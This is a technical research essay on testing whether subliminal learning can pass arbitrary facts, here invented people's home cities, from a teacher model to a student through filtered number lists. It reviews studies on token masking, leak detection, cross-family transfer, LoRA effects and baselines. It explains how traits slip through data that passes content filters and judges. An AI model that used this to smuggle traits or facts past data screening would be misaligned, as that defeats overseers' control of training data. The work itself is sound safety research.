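The teacher picks "the", so its text contains no city and passes every filter. But a student that trains on the middle column learns that Lisbon was a likely continuation. To prevent this, the experimenter can remove the forbidden tokens and divide the remaining probabilities by their sum, here 0.80, so that they add up to 1 again. The training targets then no longer show that 0.20 of the probability went to cities. They still show that "the" is 2.5 times as likely as "a", and a truly subliminal signal would have to be in differences like this.

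The student's probabilities also need to be masked. If the experimenter masked only the teacher's, the target probability for Lisbon would be zero, and training would push the student away from Lisbon at that point in the text. Tang and colleagues avoided this by removing the forbidden tokens from both models' outputs before calculating any probabilities.

Dubiński and colleagues kept the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position and masked those that failed their text filter. In the word lists, they kept only tokens made of letters, commas and spaces. In everyday answers, they masked every token that contained a digit. In both, they also masked number words such as "seven", sign words such as "minus" and words from the task's own prompt. For the French habit, they kept only the 29 tokens that occur in valid number sequences.

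Tang and colleagues measured the effect of masking. They trained teachers on synthetic documents that present bears as the most beloved animal. These teachers placed bear-related tokens among their ten most likely tokens more than a hundred times as often as the base model did, even though the screened text mentioned no animals. When the researchers removed 43 animal-name tokens from the loss, transfer between copies of the same model fell sharply, but some remained. Much of the apparent subliminal learning in this setup therefore came from explicit information in the probabilities.

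Masking only the answer is not enough. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, removed a named entity's single token from the loss, and the student's probability for that entity still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its starting value. Neighbouring tokens with similar representations were enough to raise it. So if "Lisbon" is masked, "Portugal", "Porto" or a fragment such as "Lis" could still raise its probability. This is a good reason to prefer number sequences with a short list of permitted tokens. In a fact test, though, this leakage would produce only a general bias, which randomly assigning the cities already guards against.

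### Looking for leaks that survive the filters

These checks matter most if the student does recall some of the cities, because the experimenter then has to rule out an ordinary explanation.

The simplest check is to put the carrier data in a model's prompt and ask it the test questions. Cloud and colleagues tried this with their data and could not reliably recover the trait. In the running example, the experimenter would fill the prompt with as many rows as it can hold, ask where each of the 100 people lives, and repeat this with fresh rows. If the model names about six of the 100 cities correctly, which is the chance rate, then it could not read the facts from the rows. The check could still miss a weak pattern spread over the whole dataset, because a student trains on every row and each prompt holds only some of them.

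Classifiers can cover the whole dataset. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) used an existing model that turns a text into a vector representing its meaning. For each request, they subtracted the vector of a clean model's answer from that of the suspect answer. They averaged these differences over the dataset and found the 20 terms closest to the average in a list of several hundred. When they compared against a clean copy of the teacher, a term related to the true subject was among the 20 for 97% of the datasets, with a false alarm rate of 7%. When they had only other models to compare against, the figures were 57% and 11%.

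This method found subjects in data that had already passed filters for each row, so the drift was in the collection as a whole. An experimenter testing facts always has a clean copy of the teacher, the base model, so the better figures apply. The method usually identifies a broad category, such as religion rather than Catholicism. With the invented people, it could show that the teacher's prose leans towards home towns, but not that it links a person to a city. A second check would be to give a language model the full list of people and cities and have it search the rows for any link.

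A detector's findings depend on what it has access to. Hadley and Gultepe found that the original model's gradients on number data (the directions in which training on those numbers would push its weights) correlated with the teacher's trait when they had biased the teacher with a steering vector. This shows that the numbers carry a signal for that particular model, but not that they mean anything to another reader, so it isn't evidence of a leak.

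If a detector flags some rows, the experimenter can remove them and train a new student. Feng and colleagues regenerated the Catholicism data with the same teacher and filtered it with their stronger judge. Their students then named Catholicism about half as often with the smallest LoRA, and the drop was larger with a much bigger one, though they ran each setup only once. Leaked meaning seems to explain a large part of that effect. The rest could be subliminal learning or hints that the better judge also missed. Removing rows also shrinks the dataset, which can weaken transfer by itself, so the experimenter should train another student on the original data with the same number of rows removed at random.

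Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers in the teacher's sequences at random across all its responses, which kept every number but destroyed their order and their connection to each request. Transfer in GPT-4.1 nano dropped sharply, and *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result in Qwen and Gemma models. Since all the numbers were still present, this rules out the idea that certain numbers act as code words for the trait.

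The result doesn't hold for every model. Tang and colleagues recorded how often each number came first in a teacher's lists and drew new lists from those frequencies alone, so no number depended on the others or on the request. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the original transfer of animal preferences in small models from the openly released Pythia family, and 5% to 36% in the OLMo family. The frequencies may still be meaningless, since a preference for dogs might make the number 431 more common for no reason anyone could explain. Shuffling therefore shows where the signal is but not whether it means anything.

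For prose, the equivalent is to have a model that has never learned the facts rewrite the carrier data. In Gisler and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the biased teacher did the paraphrasing. A stated fact should survive a faithful rewrite, while a signal in the teacher's choice of words should mostly disappear. If the student still recalls the cities after training on the rewritten text, the data probably leaked the facts. If it doesn't, a leak is still possible, because the rewrite may have replaced a faint hint such as "reverence" with a neutral word. Rewording does seem to weaken subliminal signals easily. According to Gisler and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues weakened transfer just by wording the student's requests differently from the teacher's.

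### Training a student from a different base model

The most influential test is to train a student from a different base model on the same data. Cloud and colleagues used it to argue that their numbers contained no ordinary hint of the trait, since a Qwen2.5 student trained on those numbers did not pick it up.

Hadley and Gultepe offer some independent support. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. The shift in animal preference was 1.9 times as large as without noise in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model. If meaningful associations carried the trait, the noise should have obscured them and made the shift smaller. Hadley and Gultepe conclude that accidental structure in the weights plays a key role, though noise might also make a model easier to shift for other reasons.

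Dubiński and colleagues ran the different-base test for letter counting by training Nemotron, a model from another family, on a Qwen teacher's everyday answers. Nemotron's letter-counting accuracy was 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control student and 9.8% before training. When they then trained Nemotron on letter counting directly, it reached 80.9% in two epochs. Any such test needs this direct training as a control, because otherwise a failure to transfer might only mean that the student is bad at learning the task.

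Later experiments have made a positive result harder to interpret. Phantom transfer does cross model families, but leaked meaning probably explains most of this, as the Catholicism data suggests, so the test worked as intended there. Results with number lists are harder to interpret. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama student on one million number lists from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The student named cats in none of 1,000 answers before training and in a few percent afterwards. A Qwen student trained on the same lists named cats in 57% to 80% of answers.

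Tang and colleagues went furthest in separating what two models can share, comparing Pythia models that differed in their random initial weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. The published models that were supposed to differ only in initial weights turned out not to, so the researchers pretrained two of their own. For each teacher-student pair, they counted the runs in which the student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did.

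| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 points |

In every row, the count was far above chance. Shared initial weights are therefore not necessary for preferences to transfer, although they help a great deal. Most cross-model gains were small, but the largest gain between two Pythia models that differed in both respects was 61 points. The strongest cross-model results in Pythia often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. Most of these models have only 160 million parameters, far fewer than a modern chat model, so gains of this size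 may not carry over to larger models.

Distillation on probabilities produced transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, but some of that transfer was the kind of leak that masking is meant to stop. When Tang and colleagues removed the animal names from the loss, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one.

So transfer to a different base model no longer proves that the data contains a readable hint, though it is still strong evidence of one if the trait is an arbitrary fact. Tang and colleagues chose animals that all their models already tended to name, and models that learned from similar web text may well share some accidental links between numbers and common animals. Consistent with this, Blank and colleagues found that a steering vector for a trait, taken from one model, also helped to predict numbers written by a different model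 with the same trait, but less reliably. Two models can't share such links for an invented person whose city was drawn at random after both had finished pretraining. If a Llama student correctly placed 30 of the 100 people after training on a Qwen teacher's output, the experimenter should first look for a leak.

A failure to transfer is weaker evidence than a success, because models differ in how well they pass on traits and pick them up. The 160-million-parameter Pythia passed its preference to every larger Pythia up to 2.8 billion parameters but picked up little from any of them. Swapping teacher and student between two models of the same size could also change the result considerably. A single student built on a different model from the teacher may learn nothing just because it is poor at picking up traits, so it makes sense to test two or three students from different model families.

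The experimenter can also measure how small a leak the different-base students would pick up, by adding rows that openly state where a few extra invented people live and training those students on the mixture. The rows mention some of these people once, others ten times and the rest a hundred times. If the students learn a person's city only after a hundred mentions, their failure to learn the 100 facts under test does not rule out that the data mentioned each of those facts ten times.

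## Training the student, and how a fact could reach it

The experimenter now trains the student, a fresh copy of the base model, on carrier data that mentions none of the 100 invented people. Any fact that reaches the student must do so through the changes to its weights as it learns to imitate the teacher's numbers. Cloud and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, these changes cannot move the student away from what the teacher learned, whether that was a fact or a preference.

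### What one small step guarantees

Suppose learning the facts moved the teacher's weights by a small step v, a list with one number for each weight. The overlap of two such steps, written with a dot, is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A positive overlap means the steps point in broadly the same direction.

The student starts from the base weights and imitates the teacher on some set of inputs, such as requests to continue a number list. Each output it has to match is a score for one possible next token at one point in the text. For output number i, let aᵢ be the list of its slopes, meaning how fast that output rises as each weight increases. Since v is small, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by about aᵢ·v. Gradient descent closes this gap by moving the student along aᵢ, in proportion to the gap. Over all the outputs, with a learning rate η, the student's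 first step is

s = η × ((a₁·v) a₁ + (a₂·v) a₂ + …)

and its overlap with the teacher's step is

s·v = η × ((a₁·v)² + (a₂·v)² + …)

Apart from the learning rate, the overlap equals the squared size of the change that v makes to the teacher's outputs on those inputs, so it can't be negative. If the student matches probabilities instead of raw scores, the overlap becomes a weighted sum, which still can't be negative.

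In a toy model with two weights and one output, suppose the teacher's step is (0.2, 0.1) and the output's slopes with respect to the weights are (1, −3). The teacher's output then changes by 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. With a learning rate of 1, the student moves by −0.1 × (1, −3) = (−0.1, 0.3). Its first weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the overlap between the two steps is still positive, at −0.02 + 0.03 = 0.01, which is the square of the teacher's output change.

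If the teacher took its step by gradient descent on the synthetic documents, v points in the direction that most quickly lowers the loss (the measure of how badly the model predicts them). A student step that overlaps with v therefore lowers that loss too. To a first approximation, the student's loss on the teacher's documents falls or stays level, although the student has never seen them. The algebra doesn't depend on what the documents say, so the conclusion is the same for a love of owls and for a list of home cities.

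However, the guarantee applies to the documents as a whole. Most tokens in a local news story have nothing to do with where anyone lives, so a student could get better at predicting news stories while getting worse at predicting the cities. Comparing two teachers avoids this problem. Suppose teachers A and B train on identical documents, except that each invented person lives in a different city in B's version. The difference between the teachers' steps then comes only from the cities. If both students imitate their teachers on the same inputs, the same algebra applies to the difference between the students' steps, so student A must favour A's documents over B's at least as much as student B does. Even then, the guarantee covers the 100 assignments together, not any single one.

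Several conditions limit what this means for a real experiment:

- The steps must be small. A teacher that has trained on 40,000 documents has taken thousands of steps, and the slopes change along the way.
- Both models must start from the same weights. Otherwise the squares turn into products of two different numbers, which can be negative.
- The student must match the teacher's probabilities. Training on sampled text adds noise.
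- The data must be unfiltered. Discarding some of the teacher's completions means that the student imitates something slightly different from the teacher.

The result also gives the sign of the overlap but not its size, so it allows an overlap of zero. The overlap depends on the square of the facts' effect on the teacher's numbers, so halving that effect cuts the student's pull towards the facts to a quarter.

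### The handwritten-digit experiment

Cloud and colleagues illustrated the result with the image classifier that prompted the Arc Constant proposal. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. The network passes a small image through two layers of 256 units and produces 13 outputs, one for each digit and three with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher on 50,000 handwritten digits, using only its ten digit outputs. They then trained a student with the same random starting weights on 60,000 images of random noise, only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs. Students classified 55% of real handwritten digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

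Since this training took many steps, the proof doesn't strictly cover it. Kitkana and Arora therefore compared, at each step, the direction in which imitation pushed the weights with the direction that would have improved digit recognition. The two agreed on 78% of steps, but only slightly. Their average cosine similarity was 0.0075, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. When the researchers removed the part of each update that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10%. So even a very weak effect, repeated over many steps, can teach a network a lot.

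The students in that last test still matched the three meaningless outputs as well as the other students had. A student can evidently imitate its carrier data well without learning any of its teacher's knowledge, so a low training loss is not a sign of transfer.

The digit result is more encouraging for facts than the owl result in one respect. The student learned something new, since a network with random weights can't recognise digits. But the teacher had learned only one thing, and the student matched exact outputs instead of sampled text. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same kind of network and identifies two further limits. The number of meaningless outputs caps how much can pass, because each input constrains the shared layers in at most that many directions. Random noise also works better than structured images, since noise activates all of the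 shared layers while structured images may barely activate the parts that matter for digits. If language models behave similarly, number lists are a poor way to pass on knowledge about people, and training the student to match the teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary on varied requests should work better.

Li and colleagues also study the guarantee over many steps. They divide the teacher's training into steps on the example being tested, which tend to help the student on that example, and steps on everything else, which can help or hurt. In the running example, 99 of every 100 synthetic documents are about someone other than the person in the question.

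### One direction for every question

The steering-vector account suggests that language models transfer much less than the digit network does. Blank and colleagues tried to reproduce the digit result by training only the network's bias terms, which add the same constant to a layer for every image, but the student's accuracy stayed near 10%. In language models, by contrast, adding a constant explained most of the effect.

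They took the average difference between the teacher's activations with and without its cat-loving prompt, at the point where its answer begins. When they removed this vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote its numbers, the preference barely passed to the student, even though the prompt was still there. When they dropped the prompt and added the vector instead, the preference passed. The student's activations had shifted in nearly the same direction. Resetting the student's activations along that direction to the base model's values removed more than half of its preference.

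The closest match to a teacher with implanted facts is one that Blank and colleagues fine-tuned on 400 questions and answers about loving cats. Transfer was weaker, with students naming cats in 19% of answers after nine epochs (passes through the data). Adding the student's vector to the base model reproduced 58% of the preference, and removing it from the student eliminated more than 80%. The account therefore isn't limited to prompted teachers, though the vector doesn't explain the whole effect.

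Amjith and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that handle both text and images. After they connected a student to an image generator, the generated images showed the teacher's favourite animal more often. A constant component of the student's change accounted for much of the shift in how it represented images.

Adding the same vector for every question suits a disposition, because a disposition should show up whatever the question. It works poorly for the 100 home cities, because raising the score of Lisbon raises it for everyone. If the student answered "Lisbon" to all 100 questions, it would be right about six times, or ten or eleven times if it always gave the most common city in the list. The change has to depend on the name for the student to give each person the right city.

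The vector has thousands of entries and could easily hold 400 bits, and later layers could respond to it differently for different names. But they would need an existing way to turn it into a different city for each name, and nothing in the base model's training would have led it to develop one. The base model has no associations with an invented person for the vector to activate. The account therefore predicts no more than the general drift towards home towns described earlier. It also has difficulty explaining how a skill such as letter counting, which Dubiński and colleagues tested, could be passed on, because the right answer changes with each input.

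Even a preference may transfer inexactly. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers favourites from lists of 30 animals, colours or cities and measured how much each of the 30 answers gained in the student. In 75% of cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. In 56% of cases, an answer from the same group did, such as green for a teacher that preferred emerald. The favourite still came first in a quarter of cases, compared with the one in 30 expected if the gains were random. Home cities could transfer just as inexactly, so the 16 cities should come from different parts of the world. Otherwise, a student that had picked up a person's region might appear to have learned nothing.

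### Where the rival accounts differ on facts

*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, by Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, attributes the transfer to divergence tokens, which occur where teachers with different biases would write different next tokens. These make up about 5% to 18% of the data. Students trained on them alone still picked up the bias, while students trained on all the other tokens picked up little or none of it. If this explanation is right, home cities can pass through text as long as teachers with different city assignments sometimes write different numbers. An experimenter can check this before training any student by having two teachers with the same people but different cities continue the same lists, then counting how often their most likely next tokens differ. These differences will probably be much rarer than those between a cat-lover and an owl-lover. If there are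 almost none, the text can transmit very little about the cities.

Hadley and Gultepe give more reason to hope that a fact could pass. They argue that any difference in the teacher's activations leaves a fine-grained trace in its numbers. They compared prompted teachers with teachers that had a steering vector added at one layer. The steered teachers' students developed a matching shift at the same layer, so the numbers carried information about how the researchers had created the bias as well as which animal it favoured. When they trained a single steering vector, instead of a full student, on the prompted teachers' numbers, it didn't pick up the preference, although ordinary students did.

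This seems to contradict Blank and colleagues, but the tests differed. Hadley and Gultepe trained a new vector at one layer, in Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Blank and colleagues extracted a vector from a student that had already learned the preference and, in Qwen, added it at every layer. It's quite possible that a constant shift describes the change in the student after training but is hard to learn directly. If the data do carry such fine detail, the numbers might contain the facts, and the harder question is whether a student can learn them through ordinary training.

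### Sampled text, probabilities and the amount of data

Averaged over many samples, training on the teacher's text pushes the student in the same direction as training on its probabilities, but sampling adds noise that is large relative to small effects. Suppose learning one person's city makes the teacher write 431 with a probability of 0.0011 instead of 0.0010. A student trained on probabilities gets this difference at every position. A student trained on sampled text needs about 400,000 numbers before the expected surplus of 431s (40 extra on top of 400) is twice the random variation. The standard dataset of 10,000 completions holds at most 100,000 numbers.

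A signal can also get into text without sampling. Schrodi and colleagues found that preferences pass even when the teacher always writes its most likely token. In that setting, a small change in probability affects the text only if it changes which token is most likely, and then it does so every time. Nief and colleagues found that this setting worked best for passing on a preference for cats, while a preference for eagles passed better when the teacher sampled more randomly. There is no evidence either way for facts. Training the student on the teacher's probabilities avoids the choice, provided that the experimenter masks them.

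Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measured how the signal builds up over training. They scored each example by how much more likely the teacher's biased prompt made it than neutral prompts did. An example's score only weakly predicted how far a single training step on it moved the student towards the trait, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27. They then sorted the examples into ten groups by score and trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps. A group's average score predicted its student's movement much better, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.85. Part of the improvement comes from averaging within groups, but the result also fits their claim that a trait passes when many small pushes add up faster than the noise does.

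When the teacher has one preference, such as liking owls, all the examples push the student towards it. With 100 people's home cities, the effect has to build up separately for each person, so a dataset large enough to pass on the owl preference may be far too small to pass on the cities.

Training longer on the same examples works less well than training on new ones. Feng and colleagues repeated 10,000 number lists for up to 40 epochs. This helped students with large LoRA adapters, but they still acquired less of the preference than students that saw 25,800 different lists twice. A fact test should therefore use more new carrier data instead of more epochs, and a million completions is a more sensible target than the usual 10,000.

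### Is the effect an artifact of LoRA?

Nief and colleagues called the effect a LoRA artifact because it was strongest at an intermediate rank and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The best rank also depended on the animal. Students of cat-loving teachers named cats in 39% of answers at rank 8 but only 1% at rank 128. Students of eagle-loving teachers did best at rank 128, naming eagles in 72% of answers. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning, in three models.

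Feng and colleagues traced the rise and fall to the learning rate. Nief and colleagues had used one rate for every rank, but with their scaling, small add-ons need a higher rate than large ones, so the smallest ranks hardly learned. Feng and colleagues reproduced the pattern at that single rate. When they tuned the rate for each rank, the rise and fall disappeared, and transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256 for all four animals they tested. With 25,800 examples, a rank-1 student named cats in 87% of answers and a fully fine-tuned student in 3%.

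Students with higher LoRA ranks needed more data to acquire the preference. With 250,000 examples, students at every rank acquired it, and full fine-tuning came close as the data approached a million examples. Penalising large weight changes also helped high-rank students learn it without extra data. At 10,000 examples, a rank-256 student with a tuned penalty did about as well as an ordinary rank-8 student, or better.

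This is good evidence that LoRA makes transfer easier but isn't necessary for it. Much the same seems true of the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent fails because a few very large gradients drown out the signal, and that transfer needs an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales each weight's updates. But Nief and colleagues got transfer with plain gradient descent, and so did Feng and colleagues once they had enough data. There is no reason to use anything but Adam in a fact test.

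The best rank for facts is much less clear. Feng and colleagues suspect that low ranks and penalties work because they force the student towards simple solutions, and "love cats" is a simple explanation for a large set of slightly odd number lists. They suggest that the best amount of constraint depends on how complex the teacher's bias is. A hundred arbitrary pairs of names and cities have no simple summary, so rank 1, which works best for cats, may be among the worst ranks for facts. The experimenter should therefore try at least one low and one high rank, with much more data for the high one.

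Feng and colleagues reported each rank at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, among students whose answers were still coherent. This hardly matters for effects as large as theirs, but it could produce a false positive in a test for a faint effect on facts. If 40 students all guess independently, the best will typically get the city right for about 12 of the 100 people, twice the score expected from guessing. To avoid this, the experimenter could choose the settings using 50 of the people and report results only for the other 50.

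Training can also be limited to some of the student's layers. Schrodi and colleagues passed on a preference by training a single early layer, and Nief and colleagues found that the first half of the layers accounted for most of the effect. Language models also tend to use their early layers to add what they know about a named person or place, so it would be unwise to leave these layers out of a fact test. Nobody knows whether training them alone would be enough to pass on a fact.

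### Prompt wording and random seeds

Students often show the trait only when tested with the system prompt used in training. The table gives the percentage of answers that mentioned wolves when Nief and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B at rank 32. The untrained model's rate was about 9%.

| System prompt in training | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with an empty prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
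|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50% | 13% | 20% |
| Empty | 2% | 16% | 19% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 1% | 13% | 96% |

Most students tested with an empty or ChatGPT prompt gave similar figures whatever their training, so those figures are probably close to an untrained model's with the same prompt. The prompt's exact wording can have effects that are hard to explain. Replacing "Qwen" with "Claude" in the default prompt, in both training and testing, raised the wolf figure to 74%. At rank 8, the same change cut the cat figure from 39% to below 1%.

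Nief and colleagues then switched the LoRA add-on on and off at individual tokens. Turning it on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt recovered most of the effect, and turning it off only there removed most of it. The student had apparently attached the preference to words that appeared in every training example. This is a problem for facts because the invented people's names appear in none of the carrier data. A change that takes effect at "Qwen" reaches every question in the same way, so the student could give each person a different city only if training also changed how it processes the names. The test questions should at least use the same system prompt as training, so that the student doesn't fail just because the prompt is missing.

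Results also vary widely between runs with identical settings. Over six seeds, Blank and colleagues' Qwen students named cats in 68% of answers on average, with a confidence interval from 49% to 86%. Nief and colleagues found that most of the variation came from the seed used to generate the numbers, and little from the seed used to train the student. Five students trained on one dataset therefore provide little more evidence than one student, and an experimenter should sample new carrier data for each student.

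A reused generation seed can also go unnoticed. Feng and colleagues found that the number lists released by Blank and colleagues came from about 30,000 requests that all used the same seed. The first number in each list therefore had 6.7 bits of entropy, a measure of variety, compared with 9.6 bits in freshly sampled lists. Cat preferences still passed through those lists, but the lost variety could matter much more for a faint signal about 100 people. Giving every request its own seed takes no extra effort.

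## Measuring recall against baselines

After the student has trained on the numbers, the experimenter asks it where the 100 invented people live. Any transfer of the cities is probably weak, so a crude question could miss it. A false positive is just as easy, because training on number lists changes a model's answers in ways that can look like recall.

### From free recall to probabilities

Free recall is the simplest test. The experimenter asks "Where does Judith Parrow live?" and checks whether the answer names the right city. But a chat model often declines to guess about someone it has never heard of. Slocum and colleagues saw this with events after the end of a model's training data. The model refused about half of their open-ended questions before fine-tuning and about a fifth afterwards, so they scored only the questions that each model answered. With invented people, the base model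 might refuse every time and score zero. A student that had only become more willing to guess would then get about six people right by chance and seem to have learned something.

Free-form answers also need careful marking. Nief and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the target word, so they missed the "wolverine" answers that models trained towards wolves often gave. Similarly, a student here might answer "Portugal" for someone who lives in Lisbon. The experimenter should decide before training how to count such answers.

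Multiple choice avoids both problems. The question lists all 16 cities, so a student that has not learned the facts should be right one time in 16. Listing only four cities would raise the chance rate to 25% and make each correct answer weaker evidence. Models can favour the first option, so the experimenter should ask about each person several times, with the cities in a different order each time, and score the most common answer as a single response.

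Some questions require the student to retrieve the city and then use it, such as "If it is noon in New York, what time is it where Judith Parrow lives?" These questions are poor at detecting faint transfer, since a student that can't name the city will rarely get the time right, and chance is higher than one in 16 because some cities share a time zone. They are more useful after a positive result, for checking whether the student can use the fact, since a student that fails them may only have learned to complete one kind of sentence. The experimenter should drop any questions the teacher fails.

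The most fine-grained measure uses the probabilities of possible answers instead of the answer the student gives. The experimenter computes how likely the student is to reply with each of the 16 city names, then divides each probability by their total so that the 16 numbers add up to 1. Without this last step, the probabilities can be misleadingly small. Zhao and Zhong found that Qwen2.5-7B gave the exact answer "blue" a probability of only 0.02% when asked for its favourite colour, because most of the probability went to other wordings. Among the 30 colours on their list, blue's share was 88%.

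The probability a student gives the correct answer can rise even when its top answer stays wrong. Suppose the implanted fact is that Judith Parrow lives in Lisbon, and the base model gives Rome 20% and Lisbon 3%. If training raises Lisbon to 9% and leaves Rome at 20%, the student's top answer is still Rome, which is wrong on a multiple-choice test both before and after training. But the probability of Lisbon has tripled, a gain of log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, in log probability.

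Training can change a student's answer probabilities even when the tested answer never appears in its samples. When Amjith and colleagues asked the students of owl-hating teachers for their favourite animal, the students named an owl in 0% of sampled answers. Yet on questions like this, students of teachers that hated owls or the colour crimson gave the hated thing a probability about 5 to 40 times higher than the base model did. Dubiński and colleagues tested for the habit of answering in French after a female name by comparing the log-probabilities of a French and an English answer. In some training runs, the difference between the two changed although the student never answered in French.

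The choice of scale can also change which answer seems strongest. Zhao and Zhong trained a student on numbers from a teacher that favored vermilion. Red's probability grew by the largest factor, but scarlet ended up with 83% of the total and vermilion with almost nothing. An experimenter who looked at both scales before picking one could report either red or scarlet as the strongest answer, so experimenters have to choose the scale before they see the results.

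### Naming the topic more often is not recall

The students of owl-hating teachers gave owls a higher probability both when asked which animal they hated and when asked which they loved, so the word had become more likely whatever the question. Tang and colleagues check for an extreme version of this by measuring the probability of the animal's name on arithmetic and general-knowledge prompts, where the name would be a very strange next word. If the probability rises there too, the student has learned to say the word in general, and its answer about favourites is little evidence of a preference.

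In the running example, the equivalent is a student that becomes more likely to say "Lisbon" about everyone. To remove this, the experimenter can put the log-probabilities in a table with 100 rows for the people and 16 columns for the cities. Write ℓ(i, c) for the entry for person i and city c, and adjust every entry as follows:

r(i, c) = ℓ(i, c) − (mean of row i) − (mean of column c) + (mean of the whole table)

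Zhao and Zhong apply this adjustment, called double-centring, to their tables. If Lisbon's probability doubles for everyone, every entry in its column rises by 1 bit, and so does the column's mean. The row means and the overall mean each rise by 1/16 of a bit, and these two changes cancel each other, so the adjusted entries stay the same. Only a rise that differs between people changes them, so the average of r over the 100 correct pairs measures recall without being inflated by a drift towards a topic.

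### What each comparison removes

A score means little until the experimenter has asked other models the same questions.

| Comparison | What it removes or sets |
|---|---|
| Untouched base model | Lucky guesses from the names or the wording |
| Control student of the base model | Side effects of training on number lists |
| Control student of a teacher trained on equally long documents about other facts | Side effects of document training on the teacher's numbers |
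| Swapped answers | Everything that doesn't depend on who lives where |
| Student trained directly on the documents | The upper limit for this training setup and these questions |
| System prompt or steering vector | Answers that the base model can give with a nudge |
| Preference implanted in the same teacher | The possibility that the pipeline can't pass on anything |

Anthropic's summary of the original experiment used the first two rows as its baselines. The two sometimes agree. In a replication with Qwen2.5-7B, Li and colleagues found that the base model named cats in 3.1% of answers and the control student in 2.9%, against 91.1% for the student of a cat-loving teacher. But the base model alone can be misleading. Nief and colleagues' smallest students of a wolf-loving teacher named wolves in 1% of answers, compared with 9% for the base model. Zhao and Zhong found that early in training,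 after 43 steps, blue had become less likely in the students of 29 out of 30 colour-loving teachers, including the one that loved blue. Comparing that student with only the base model would have suggested that it had acquired a dislike of blue.

A control student taught by the base model still differs in one way, because its teacher never trained on synthetic documents. Training on such documents changes a model's numbers whatever the documents are about. Tang and colleagues therefore give each student a matched control taught by a placebo teacher, which trained on synthetic documents that don't mention animals. For the running example, the best placebo documents would describe 100 other invented people living in the same 16 cities. A placebo about baking would control for the general effect of document training, but not for any drift towards talk of home towns.

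A student trained directly on the teacher's documents shows the highest recall to expect from the student under test, which sees only unrelated outputs. Both students should use the same LoRA rank and learning rate. If the directly trained student learns only 70 of the 100 cities, then either the LoRA adapter is too small or the questions are too hard, and the student under test can't be expected to do better.

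The system prompt and the steering vector test whether the base model can already do what the student does. For invented facts, a useful prompt would tell the base model to guess confidently, which would show how much of a student's score comes from refusing less often. A prompt that contains the answers would be useless, since any capable model could copy them. For a more demanding vector test, Dubiński and colleagues trained a vector directly on a task's correct answers instead of extracting it from a student, and an experimenter could do the same with the 100 people. If the best single vector got 30 cities right, a student with 12 might have learned no more than a constant shift in its activations.

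### A preference in the same teacher

If no student learns any cities, the experimenter needs to know whether the pipeline was working. The most convincing positive control is a preference implanted in the same teacher that holds the facts. The experimenter adds documents expressing a love of cats to the teacher's training corpus, then asks each student about both cats and cities. If the students pick up the love of cats but none of the cities, the pipeline worked, and the teacher's numbers transmitted the preference but not the facts. If they pick up neither, the pipeline may have failed, so the experiment can't show whether facts transfer.

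The preference should be one that other researchers have already passed on in the same base model. In Qwen2.5-7B, cats are a good choice and dolphins a poor one. The documents need tuning too, because a teacher can have a strong preference and still fail to pass it on. Tang and colleagues rewrote their corpus about bears in several ways. When they moved the statements of preference from the end of each document to the start, the teacher preferred bears about as strongly as before, but its students acquired much less of the preference. Writing the statements in the first person strengthened the teacher's preference but weakened the transfer. Checking that the teacher prefers cats is therefore not enough, and the experimenter should first run the preference alone through the pipeline.

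A second trait can also interfere with the first. Zhao and Zhong told teachers to love two colours at once and trained one student per pair, 100 in all. They compared these with a control student whose teacher was told only to love "two colors". When the two colours shifted the teacher's activations in opposing directions, the student preferred one colour more than the control did and the other less in 58% of pairs, compared with 22% when the directions were similar. Nobody knows whether a love of cats would interfere with home cities, so the experimenter should also train teachers that hold only the facts.

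### Scoring against two answer keys

A neutral control can miss a side effect that appears only when the teacher has some trait, whichever trait it is. Amjith and colleagues used their students as the text encoder of an image generator, and looked at images in which the original model already used a student's favourite colour. The student raised that colour's share of the pixels from 43.8% to 47.6%, while neutral students didn't raise it (42.7%). But students whose teachers loved a different colour raised it just as much, to 47.8%, so the increase doesn't show that the particular colour preference transferred.

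The swapped-answer design builds this third comparison into the experiment. The experimenter makes two answer keys for the same 100 people. Key A is the original random assignment. In key B, each person gets a city drawn at random from the other 15. Teacher A learns one key and teacher B the other, from documents that are identical except for the city names, and each writes numbers for its own student. The experimenter then marks both students against both keys. The results might look like this:

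| | Correct by key A | Correct by key B |
|---|---|---|
| Student of teacher A | 12 | 6 |
| Student of teacher B | 5 | 11 |

Each student acts as the control for the other. Both teachers trained on the same number of documents about the same people, so a drift towards home towns, more frequent guessing or a tendency to answer Lisbon should affect both columns equally. If the base model places some people correctly under key A because of how their names sound, student B also gets those points.

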